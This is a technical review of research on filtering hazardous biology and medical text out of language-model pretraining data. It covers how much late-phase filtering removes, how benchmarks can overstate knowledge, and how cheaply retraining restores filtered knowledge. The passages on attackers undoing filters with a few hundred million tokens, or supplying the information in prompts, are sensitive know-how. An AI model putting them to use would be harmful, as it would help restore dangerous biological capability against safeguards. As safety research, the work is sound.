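When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the last tenth of the run was the best of the ten positions, but the curve turned upwards again just before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found the same dip slightly before the end. With a constant rate, or one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, models fitted the very last batches much better than the rest. The position that counts most can therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule.

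The coefficients alone predict early batches poorly. To predict the shape of a curve, Bergsma and colleagues use

predicted loss = 1 − √c(t) × tᵐ,

where t is now the fraction of the run completed, the loss and c are on relative scales, and m is an exponent fitted to small models. The factor tᵐ discounts early updates. The gradient from an early batch was right for the weights of that time, but the weights have since moved, and the step that would now lower the loss on that batch may be a different one. With m fitted on 111M models, the predicted shapes correlated at about 0.98 with the real ones in models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

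In a larger test, the researchers took a 3.9B model that had already seen 900 billion tokens and trained it on another 18 billion, inserting 1.3 billion tokens rich in mathematics either halfway through or at the end. Inserting them halfway through worked better at all three learning rates they tried, though the differences were small. Their hypothesis is about positions within one run, and between runs with different optimizer settings, a lower re-evaluation loss only weakly predicted which run would perform better.

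The moving average may also explain why annealing on mathematics problems hardly helped Llama 3 405B. Bergsma and colleagues point to the learning rate, which fell from 0.0000008 to zero over the last 40 million tokens, or about three steps. Steps with such a low learning rate have coefficients of practically zero in the average, so the model could retain almost nothing from them.

This explanation doesn't depend on the doubtful figure of 40 million tokens. Even if the phase had lasted 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 steps, the learning rates of all its steps would have added up to only 0.001, compared with about 1.8 in O'Brien and colleagues' final phase. The explanation does assume that Meta's test on mathematics problems used the same schedule as the real final phase. Meta's explanation, that the model could already reason well, may also be partly right, since a model that already solves most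 of the problems has little to gain.

### What happens to old text when the new text leaves it out

The gradient at each step is an average over the tokens in the batch. Each document in the batch adds a term that makes the model more likely to predict that document. A document that the filter removed adds no term, so removing it doesn't make the model less likely to predict it. What the model learned from similar documents in the main phase can then fade only through weight decay, which shrinks the old updates, or interference, where updates for other text may disturb them.

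The first of these can be calculated for the models of O'Brien and colleagues. Their final phase of 50 billion tokens, at about 4.19 million per step, took 11,921 steps. They list a peak learning rate of 0.0003, which fell to zero along a cosine curve after a brief warm-up, and a weight decay of 0.1. The average rate is half the peak, so the product of all the decay factors is about

exp(−0.1 × 0.00015 × 11,921) ≈ 0.84.

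If the optimizer applied weight decay as AdamW does, every update from the main phase kept about 84% of the coefficient it had when that phase ended. This figure depends little on the exact peak learning rate, and would be 87% at a peak of 0.000225.

The same calculation for the main phase, which took 119,209 steps with a final rate of 0.000012, gives a factor of about 0.16. Together the two factors divide up the finished weights:

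| Source of the finished weights | Share of tokens | Share of the moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | – | 13% |
| Main phase | 90.9% | 71% |
| Final phase | 9.1% | 16% |

Each token in the final phase has about 2.3 times the coefficient of a token in the main phase. This ratio is a first estimate of w, the extra influence of late tokens. At 2.3, the final phase supplies about a fifth of the flagged biology text's influence, and the rest comes from earlier documents that a late filter doesn't screen. For the final phase to supply half, w would have to be 9. The true influence of late text could be greater than this estimate, which ignores the fading of early updates seen in the re-evaluation curves.

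The 84% doesn't measure how much knowledge the model keeps. Weight decay shrinks all the old updates by the same factor, and the network's normalisation layers cancel much of a uniform change in scale. When the shrinkage does make predictions worse, the gradient from new text pushes the weights back, to the extent that the new text depends on them. The figure also leaves out interference, where a new update cancels an old one's effect on a particular answer even though the old one may keep its whole coefficient. Repetition matters too, since a fact taught by thousands of batches should survive better than one that appeared once.

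### A test on a recent recipe

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) provides numbers for comparing weight decay with interference. It describes an open mid-training recipe from NVIDIA for models that work as software agents. About three quarters of the text is material such as code repositories, merged code changes and records of agents at work. Text replayed from the last part of pretraining makes up 20%, and long documents make up 5%.

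The larger of their two models has 120 billion parameters, and they trained it at a constant rate of 0.00001 after a short warm-up. They tracked four groups of general benchmarks:

| Benchmark group | Before mid-training | After 25B tokens | After 65B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.4 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| Code | 80.8 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| Common sense | 87.5 | 87.1 | 86.7 |

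No group moved more than 1.2 points from its starting value. With batches of 64 sequences of 256,000 tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, 65 billion tokens take about 3,900 steps. The old weights keep about 99.6% of their coefficient over those steps, so the calculation and the benchmarks both suggest very little loss.

The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, shows how misleading the coefficient can be. Singhal and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens at three different learning rates. The second column of this table applies the formula above to their listed settings:

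| Learning rate | Old weights' coefficient | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 100% | 79.4 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| 0.00001 | about 99% | 78.5 | 66.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.00003 | about 98% | 76.7 | 61.5 | 74.3 |
| 0.00005 | about 97% | 76.8 | 63.3 | 61.7 |

At the highest learning rate, weight decay leaves the old weights with about 97% of their coefficient, yet the score on the mathematics test MATH-500 falls by 18 points and the MMLU score by less than three. Weight decay can hardly explain such a large drop in one skill and such a small drop in the others. Interference is the more likely cause, and it grows with the size of the steps. How much a model forgets in its final phase therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the ability being tested.

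Neither result properly tests filtering. The replayed text presumably covered the subjects of the benchmarks, so the model kept seeing some of what it was supposed to remember. A biology filter would remove biology from the replayed text too, which might cause more forgetting. Kotha and Liang likewise found that replaying general text considerably reduced forgetting of the general domain.

The larger model could already handle inputs of up to a million tokens, but mid-training used sequences of only 256,000, so this ability went without practice. After 25 billion tokens, its score on a long-context test at the full million had fallen from 79.9 to 33.0. About 9 billion tokens of long-context training then brought it back to 81.0. A skill left out of late training can evidently deteriorate sharply. But handling very long inputs is a different kind of ability from recalling a fact, and the quick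 recovery suggests that much of what the skill needed was still in the weights.

### Why late omission is not the reverse of late addition

The final phase in O'Brien and colleagues' work contains 4.7 billion tokens of flagged text. If a model had never been trained on text about the subject, those tokens would be its entire exposure, and they would come at a point in training where text counts for more than average. If the model had already seen 42.1 billion such tokens in the main phase, the same text would raise its exposure by only 11%, and filtering the final phase would prevent only that increase.

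Additional text on a subject also has diminishing returns. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, the loss on a target domain fell as a power of the number of distinct target tokens, so each doubling brought a smaller improvement than the one before. The first few billion tokens on a subject should therefore teach a model far more than the last few billion. Adding text late can work well because it gives the model its first exposure to a subject or greatly increases a small one. If the model has already seen a lot of text on an unwanted subject, leaving out the last of it removes only the most redundant part. What the model learned earlier is left to fade through interference from other training, which doesn't target that subject.

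Filtering only the final phase comes closer to filtering the whole run when the subject is rare in the main phase and common in the final one. A late filter then keeps out much of what the model would have learned about the subject, though only because the curated mixture contained so much of it. This was true to some extent of O'Brien and colleagues' mixture. They made it richer in science than OLMo 2's, partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on their biology test, and academic papers supplied 22.9% of its tokens. With a mixture like that, an unfiltered final phase could teach the model much of what filtering the main phase had kept out. But filtering only the final phase would still leave the model with whatever it had learned in the main phase and not lost in later training.

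## Does filtering the final phase remove knowledge learned earlier?

Filtering the final phase probably removes very little of the knowledge learned earlier, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing it with models of a realistic size. They varied the filter in both phases, but every filtered model they trained had a filtered main phase. Rathi and Radford started filtering partway through some smaller runs, and the late start made filtering much less effective.

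### The models and the two filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Half of the 50 billion tokens in the final phase came from web text that hadn't appeared in the main phase. Most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions or questions with answers. They stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the questions on the team's main test.

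The blocklist contains 6,178 terms. The language model that extracted them also checked whether each one was relevant to biological risk on its own. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, but the list still includes broad ones such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were about that subject, so the blocklist alone throws out about as much harmless text as relevant text. The harmless share is probably higher in a web corpus, where relevant documents are rarer.

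The classifier scores each flagged document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is so low that only documents that look almost certainly harmless pass.

Both filtered models in the main part of the paper used only the blocklist in the main phase. In the final phase, the "Strong Filter" model again used only the blocklist, while the "Weak Filter" model added the classifier. Despite their names, the models differ only in the last 50 billion tokens. The team replaced the documents that the Weak Filter removed from the final phase with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of science stayed about the same.

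### How the tests measure knowledge

The main test, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing gives 25%. But a model can score much higher without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer gives 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing them. The other 868 form the "robust" test. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total shows that the three models still got between 27% and 34% of the robust questions right from the options alone. The 25% that random guessing gives is therefore a rather low floor for this test, and a model that scores 35% on it may know very little about the subject. (The three models are much larger than 6.9 billion parameters,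 though, and may be better at spotting a plausible option.)

A second test, called a cloze test, hides the options so the model can't compare them. For each of 1,076 suitable questions, the evaluation program computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, corrects for their length, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Random guessing would again score 25%.

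The choice of questions affects which filter looks better:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The 868 robust ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Blocklist alone in both phases | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Blocklist alone, with the classifier added in the final phase | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The model with the stricter final phase scores slightly lower than the other filtered model on the full test but slightly higher on the robust questions. The two models differ most on the guessable questions, where a right answer is the weakest evidence of knowledge.

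### What the grid of filters shows

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues give results for all four combinations of the two filters across the two phases. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper has the same numbers. With "no filter" as a third option for each phase, there are nine possible designs, and the team tested five. Each cell below gives the robust score, then the cloze score.

| | Final phase: no filter | Final phase: blocklist and classifier | Final phase: blocklist alone |
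|---|---|---|---|
| **Main phase: no filter** | 42.97% / 36.34% | not tested | not tested |
| **Main phase: blocklist and classifier** | not tested | 35.25% / 25.74% | 36.75% / 25.19% |
| **Main phase: blocklist alone** | not tested | 33.99% / 26.77% | 35.37% / 24.44% |

Filtering both phases lowered the robust score by 6 to 9 points and the cloze score by 10 to 12. All four filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze test, so they show almost no sign of the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out.

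Changing only the final-phase filter made much less difference. Moving from the classifier to the blocklist alone raised the robust score by 1.4 or 1.5 points, depending on the main-phase filter, and lowered the cloze score by 0.6 or 2.3. A stricter filter should lower both scores, so at least one of these score changes is probably noise. Changing only the main-phase filter moved the scores by a similar amount, 0.8 to 1.4 points.

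Differences this small are hard to tell from chance. With 868 questions, a score of about 35% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to about 2.3 points. The paper's tables also give slightly different scores for the same unfiltered model on the robust test (42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55%). Each cell of the grid comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs of the same design. The effect of filtering both phases is much less likely to be due to chance, because it is about 2.7 to 6 standard errors in size and appears in all four filtered models on both tests.

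The grid compares a strict late filter (the classifier) with an even stricter one (the blocklist), but never compares a late filter with none, so it doesn't show that the final phase hardly matters. The blocklist removes everything the classifier removes, plus documents that make up another 4.4% of the final phase. Most of these extra documents are presumably harmless biology, so removing them should have little effect on the target knowledge even if late text had an enormous influence.

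The general knowledge scores need similar care. With the looser final-phase filter, the average over four general benchmarks was 1.2 to 2.4 points higher. Most of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where one pair of models scored 47.29% and 54.05%. But the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47.08% in this grid and 51.87% in another table, so a gap of several points on this test may not be caused by the filter.

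### The two missing designs

The grid doesn't include a run that filters only the final phase or one that filters only the earlier phase. It therefore doesn't measure what knowledge late filtering removes on its own, or what a model learns when it sees the unfiltered data only in the final phase.

No study from 2026 appears to have run either of them, although the starting points are public. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, describes a collection of 18 models on *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model. Models from the main phase come with 101 checkpoints each, and models from the final phase with 11. O'Brien and colleagues' online list of released models includes the unfiltered model as it stood just before the final phase. A team could resume training from there on a filtered mixture, which would take a small fraction of the computation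 of a whole run.

Testing the released checkpoints could give a hint without training any new models. If the unfiltered model had already reached most of its 36% cloze score before the final phase, it would have learned most of what the test measures in the main phase, and a late filter could have prevented only the remaining gain. The model might still forget some biology during a final phase that contains none. The test also wouldn't separate the effect of the new text from that of the falling learning rate, which raised multiple-choice scores in the OLMo 2 trials without any change of data.

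A single new run might not settle the question either. In the grid, using the blocklist alone in both phases lowers the robust score by 7.6 points and the cloze score by 11.9. In the moving-average calculation for these models, the final phase accounted for about a fifth of the flagged text's influence. If filtering that phase achieved a fifth of the full effect, which is a very rough guess, the scores would fall by about 1.5 and 2.4 points. Drops that small would be hard to distinguish from no effect. The cloze test could still show whether filtering only the final phase works nearly as well as filtering the whole run, which is the result a developer would most like to see.

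Results from these models might also overstate what late filtering would do in a commercial run. The unfiltered model is weak for its size, scoring 43% on the robust test, compared with 58% for OLMo 2 7B and 65% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Those models trained on far more text, so each fact probably appeared more often in their data before the final phase. Their final phases were also a smaller part of the run. Both differences should make it harder for a late filter to remove knowledge, though larger models may forget differently.

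Other work on removing dangerous knowledge also filters the whole run. Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the data left after a classifier had removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Comparing the two models can show how well filtering works, but not how much of the effect comes from each part of the run.

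### How Rathi and Radford filter medicine

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted the models to retain. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or the genetics of healthy organisms. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

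Their filter works on individual tokens. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They labelled tokens with the help of features related to medicine, then trained the filter, a small classifier, to reproduce those labels. Filtering by token matters because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of them, but only half of the tokens in those flagged documents were medical.

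The filter has two versions:

- **Loss masking** leaves the medical tokens in the text but ignores the model's errors in predicting them. The model still gets these tokens as context for predicting the words that follow.
- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a marker, so the model gets no medical words as context either.

To measure the effect, the researchers ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. Let C be the computation used to train the filtered model, and let C′ be the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text. The slowdown is then

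slowdown = C / C′.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the model filtered by removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation, a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. After some training on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the filtered 1.8B models scored around chance on two medical exams, while their scores in the subjects the filtering was meant to keep hardly changed.

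### What happens when filtering starts late

In an appendix, Rathi and Radford consider a developer who would rather filter only part of the corpus, or only the mid-training data. They trained several series of models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when in the run loss masking began. Until then, the models learned from medical tokens as usual.

Delaying the start by 40% of the run made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by the slowdown. For example, if masking from the first step gave a slowdown of 100, masking after 40% of the run would give a slowdown of only about 10, so the model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a tenth of the computation. The researchers conclude that filtering only towards the end is "exponentially worse" than filtering throughout.

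The delayed models are the best available evidence on whether leaving a subject out makes a model forget it. For the last 60% of the run, they were not trained to predict any token the filter caught, yet they kept much of the benefit of the first 40%. That fits with how omission works, since leaving out a document doesn't train the model against what it learned earlier.

A final-phase filter would start much later than this, after 91% of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' models and after about 97% in Olmo 3. If the slowdown kept shrinking tenfold for every 40% of delay, filtering from 91% onward would be nearly 200 times less effective than filtering from the first step. A small model's slowdown may be less than 200-fold even when the whole run is filtered, so the late filter would have no measurable effect on it. This is a crude extrapolation from one delay, but a later start is very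 unlikely to work better than an earlier one in the same set-up.

The set-up differs from a real final phase in several ways, some of which could make late filtering look worse than it is. The learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so the model took larger steps on early text than on later text. If the curve began right after the warm-up, the first 40% of the steps accounted for about 60% of the learning rate summed over the run. A schedule with a long plateau would give early text less of an advantage. A final phase that raises the learning rate again could also disturb old knowledge more than the small steps at the end of a cosine run.

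Loss masking may also have helped the models retain medical knowledge. Medical words still appeared as context, so the models could use that knowledge to predict the ordinary words nearby. Rathi and Radford note that masking may let a model form useful representations of the masked subject. A filter that removed whole documents would remove this training too, and might cause more forgetting.

The data mixture also stayed the same throughout the run, whereas a curated final phase may contain more text on the subject than earlier data. Filtering that phase would then have a larger effect, but mostly by preventing new learning.

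Finally, these models are small. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest trained on roughly 10 billion tokens. The researchers measured loss on medical articles because models of this size are too weak for medical exams to show a difference. A rise in loss could mean that a model has forgotten facts or become less used to the articles' vocabulary and style. If anything, this ambiguity strengthens the result, because the late filter did much worse than the early one even with both kinds of forgetting counted.

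### Active suppression and late exposure

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also worked with medical text and models of up to about 1 billion parameters, but it varied the start of an intervention other than filtering. The researchers regularly took a gradient step in the reverse direction, which makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. They started these steps at the beginning of the run, after 20% of it or after 60%, and found that the intervention was more durable when it started later. This seems to conflict with the results above, but all the models in the comparison had the most medical fifth of the corpus removed from the first step onwards.

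At all three model sizes Glarou and Jaggi compared, starting after 60% made it hardest to teach the model medicine afterwards. With 521 million parameters, the late start required 16.0 times as much further training on medical text as filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for the early start. The late start also did more damage to biology, the neighbouring subject. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training hasn't yet separated medicine from related subjects, so a reverse step at that stage damages its knowledge of both.

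The contrast with Rathi and Radford makes sense because a reverse step acts directly on what the model can predict about medicine, while a filter only stops adding to it. At 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also tried reverse steps without any filtering. Starting them after 60% of the run still made medicine harder to relearn than in a filtered model, though combining them with filtering harmed general ability less. A developer with an unfiltered main phase may therefore remove more of the unwanted knowledge by training against the text than by leaving it out of the final phase. The evidence is weak because it comes from one small model size, and the researchers pretrained each model with only one random seed.

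The reverse question, how much a model learns from text that arrives late, has some indirect evidence too. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some started with only safe text and later received additional material, including harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers. The study was mainly about behaviour, but the researchers also tested general knowledge:

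| Start of the additional material | TriviaQA (factual questions) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| From the first step | 12.7% | 37.2% |
| After 20% of the run | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| After 60% of the run | 5.8% | 35.6% |
| Never | 6.0% | 36.1% |

The model that received the material for the last 40% of the run did no better on factual questions than the one that never received it. This is a little surprising, given how quickly late text can improve a model's mathematics. One explanation is that learning scattered facts takes more repetition than learning a type of problem, and the models that started late received less of the additional material in total. But the rewritten pages weren't about trivia, and the averages barely differ. This is at most weak evidence that an unfiltered final phase wouldn't fully undo a filtered main phase. A final phase with a high concentration of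 papers on the filtered subject could well teach more.

### Question practice can look like knowledge

A final phase teaches models both facts and how to answer questions. In the mixture used by O'Brien and colleagues, Flan alone supplied 8.4 billion tokens in 28.6 million documents, many of them multiple-choice questions. A biology filter would remove some of the biology questions, and with less practice the model might do worse on a biology test even if no facts had been lost.

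The researchers tested whether a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions could explain their results. They trained the unfiltered model and the Weak Filter model further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after filtering them with the blocklist. On the robust test, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the Weak Filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so a lack of practice doesn't explain it.

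Another test supports the same conclusion. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Evidently they could understand and answer questions about the subject but lacked the information.

So the objection fails for the effect of filtering both phases, but it is more serious when only the final phase changes. Extra practice added about two points. That is as much as most of the differences between final-phase filters in the grid, and more than the 1.5 points by which a late filter would change the robust score, according to a rough estimate. Two models with equal knowledge could differ by this much because one had seen more questions.

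A failed experiment in the same paper shows that scores can also rise without any new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then mixed them into the final training phase of models trained with a strict filter. They expected the false text to suppress the target knowledge further, but it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the answer options.

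Anyone who runs the missing experiments will therefore need measures that depend less on practice with questions. The cloze test is better than multiple choice because the model never sees the options, though the false text raised some cloze scores too. Loss on held-out papers about the subject requires no questions, but it also responds to changes in style. If a late filter lowered the cloze score and raised the loss on such papers, while leaving other science unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence of forgetting than a small drop on one multiple-choice test. The result would still cover only one subject, and might not apply to others. Biology and medicine consist largely of specific facts, whereas finding flaws in software is a skill that a model can practise on ordinary code, so it might be even more likely to persist through a filtered final phase.

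## How easily does the missing knowledge come back?

Restoring a model's knowledge of a topic that was filtered out of the whole run takes more training than undoing a typical post-training safeguard, but still only a small amount. A model with only its final phase filtered has already learned the topic in the main phase, so it would probably recover the knowledge much sooner. This last point is an inference, because the filtered models in the retraining studies below were all trained on filtered data from the first step.

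### What a low test score can hide

A model can fail a test because it never learned the answers, or because later training stops it from giving answers it did learn. Both models may score at chance, but they respond differently to further training, which has to teach the first model the subject and only has to undo the suppression in the second. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which a little more training can remove.

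The rate of recovery is therefore evidence of what was in the weights. If training on a small amount of text about the subject brings back a lot of knowledge, most of that knowledge was probably already in the weights. Training on text about other subjects is a cleaner test, because that text can't teach the missing facts.

O'Brien and colleagues ran this test with general encyclopaedia text. They compared their filtered models with an unfiltered one treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Before any further training, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice biology test and slightly worse on the cloze test. Training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

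A much worse score on the missing knowledge doesn't always make that knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi trained two 113-million-parameter models that differed only in whether ordinary training and the reverse steps against medical text shared the optimizer's running statistics. Loss on medical articles ended 0.47 above the unfiltered model's with separate statistics and 10.99 above it with shared statistics. The larger gap looks like total ignorance, but the two models needed almost the same amount of retraining, respectively 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as a model with filtering alone.

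### How much retraining whole-run filtering withstands

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models twice through the biology papers used to build their blocklist. They report that the models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

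The experiment ended at that point, so it shows how much training the models withstood but not how much full recovery would take. That amount is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in the original run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the same amount of training as enough to undo the filter and estimate that it would cost less than 100 dollars in computing time.

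O'Brien and colleagues concede that the budget is small, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They think the real obstacle may be getting good text. The WMDP datasets and tests, which supplied their biology papers, cost over $200,000 to produce, and hazardous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. How much of it someone would need is unknown.

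The filtered models could still use biology supplied in the prompt, so an attacker can get around a filter without retraining. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text used together.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a finished model. For unlearning, they used a standard method that pushes the model's internal activity on medical text towards a random direction. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such text.

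| Filter, at 1.8 billion parameters | Retraining needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Loss masking of medical tokens | 3 times |
| Removal of medical tokens | 13 times |

The unlearned model started with by far the highest loss, about three times that of the model with medical tokens removed, but its loss dropped steeply within a couple of steps. This would be expected if unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. The filtered models improved more gradually.

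The gap between filtering and unlearning widened with model size. But as a share of the original training computation, every method, including filtering, became easier to undo as models grew, and unlearning weakened fastest. The figure of 13 applies only to token removal. Filtering whole documents, the method closest to what O'Brien and colleagues did, had a much smaller advantage.

### Filtered protein models

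Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of words and learn by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use these models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

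Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger. But training the filtered models on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost under $80 and took at most about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the original training.

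The recovery seems to have been real, not an artifact of one score. The researchers later trained the recovered and unfiltered 3B models on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins outside the training set, the two models' average correlations with the measurements differed by at most 0.001. A model that was still filtered ended 0.063 lower.

Recovering the missing knowledge took more computation in larger models, partly because every token takes more computation in a larger model. On one group of viral proteins, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 with 3 billion. The 3B model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, so it may not have needed more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model per design, so the increase is weak evidence that filtering will protect much larger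 models.

Training on non-viral measurements alone also improved the filtered protein model's predictions for viral proteins, though the model still did worse than an unfiltered one given the same extra training. General rules about proteins evidently carry over to viruses. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact about a laboratory experiment from general rules, which may be why unrelated text didn't help O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

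### Why the language-model results differ so much

Glarou and Jaggi report a far less reassuring result for filtering alone. Their largest filtered model, with 1.03 billion parameters, matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles after training on only about 0.1 million tokens of them. With active suppression added to the filter, it needed 2.09 million tokens.

| Models | What the researchers measured | Further tokens | Share of original training |
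|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9B | Accuracy on narrow biology questions | 305 million, when the test ended | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03B, filter only | Loss on medical articles | 0.10 million, to match the unfiltered model | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03B, filter and suppression | Loss on medical articles | 2.09 million, to match the unfiltered model | 0.01% |

The budgets for filtering alone differ by a factor of about 3,000, but they don't measure the same thing. The loss on medical articles covers every word in them, including standard phrases, layout and ordinary English. The filtered 1B model's loss started only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, so it gave the correct next token, on average, about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model did. In Glarou and Jaggi's set-up, 0.1 million tokens is two or three training steps, in which a model can pick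 up the style of a medical article but hardly any medical knowledge.

Their own tests support this explanation. At three smaller sizes, they stopped retraining as soon as a model matched the unfiltered loss on articles, then measured its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. These are the results for 521 million parameters, where zero would mean parity with the unfiltered model:

| Model | Medical articles needed | Excess loss on answers before | Excess loss on answers after |
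|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12M tokens | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18M tokens | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.16M tokens | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58M tokens | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The document-filtered model had caught up on articles but was no better at answering questions, so by the second measure the knowledge hadn't come back. Its answers on other subjects also became slightly worse, so drifting away from the question format may have hidden a small gain. Unlearning had added a large excess loss on top of filtering, but almost all of the added loss disappeared within a few steps.

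Accuracy on a narrow test has the opposite weakness, because it can stay flat while a model learns things the test doesn't cover. It can also rise without the model gaining knowledge. That may have happened when O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the filtered models' internal activity without retraining them. Multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but cloze scores didn't.

The filters probably account for some of the difference too. Glarou and Jaggi's filter caught 99% of medical documents in a labelled test. But medicine is a broad subject, and Rathi and Radford found medical words scattered through most documents, so a model can learn a good deal of medical language from the documents a filter leaves in. Consistent with this, Glarou and Jaggi's largest models needed 2.2 times as much retraining to recover the knowledge after token filtering as after document filtering. Specialised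 virology is presumably concentrated in fewer documents, so a document filter would leave less of it in.

Model size alone explains less than one might expect. Between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, the amount of text needed to match the unfiltered model after document filtering fell only from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. But O'Brien and colleagues' models were nearly seven times as large as the largest of these and were trained on about 27 times as much text. Their unfiltered model had learned specific facts that a 1B model with a short training run would never have learned, so the filtered models had to learn more to match it.

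The choice of measure looks like the main reason for the gap, since two measures gave opposite results on Glarou and Jaggi's models. Running both measures on O'Brien and colleagues' released models would test this. Recovery times are also hard to compare, because Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that recovery speed depends on more than the information removed, so slow recovery alone does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

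### Why late suppression lasts but late filtering does not

Delay made Rathi and Radford's filter much less effective, but it made Glarou and Jaggi's suppression harder to undo. This table gives the retraining needed after suppression, relative to filtering alone:

| Model size | Suppression from the first step | After 20% of the run | After 60% of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 3.05 times | 3.01 times | 3.67 times |
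| 224M | 4.07 times | 6.11 times | 6.78 times |
| 521M | 13.5 times | not tested | 16.0 times |

A filter ran throughout these experiments, so delaying suppression did not let in unwanted text the way delaying a filter does. After a late start, Glarou and Jaggi also took reverse steps more often to keep the total number the same, but less ordinary training followed to repair the damage.

The closer spacing of the steps does not appear to explain the difference. In a test at 113 million parameters, a model that used the closer spacing from the beginning took more reverse steps in total than the late-start model and lost about as much general ability. It needed 2.77 times as much retraining as filtering alone, compared with 3.67 times for the late start.

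The advantage of starting late isn't large. Starting early gave 83%, 60% and 85% as much resistance as starting late at the three sizes, with no clear trend. Every suppressed model reached the unfiltered loss on medical articles within the tested budget.

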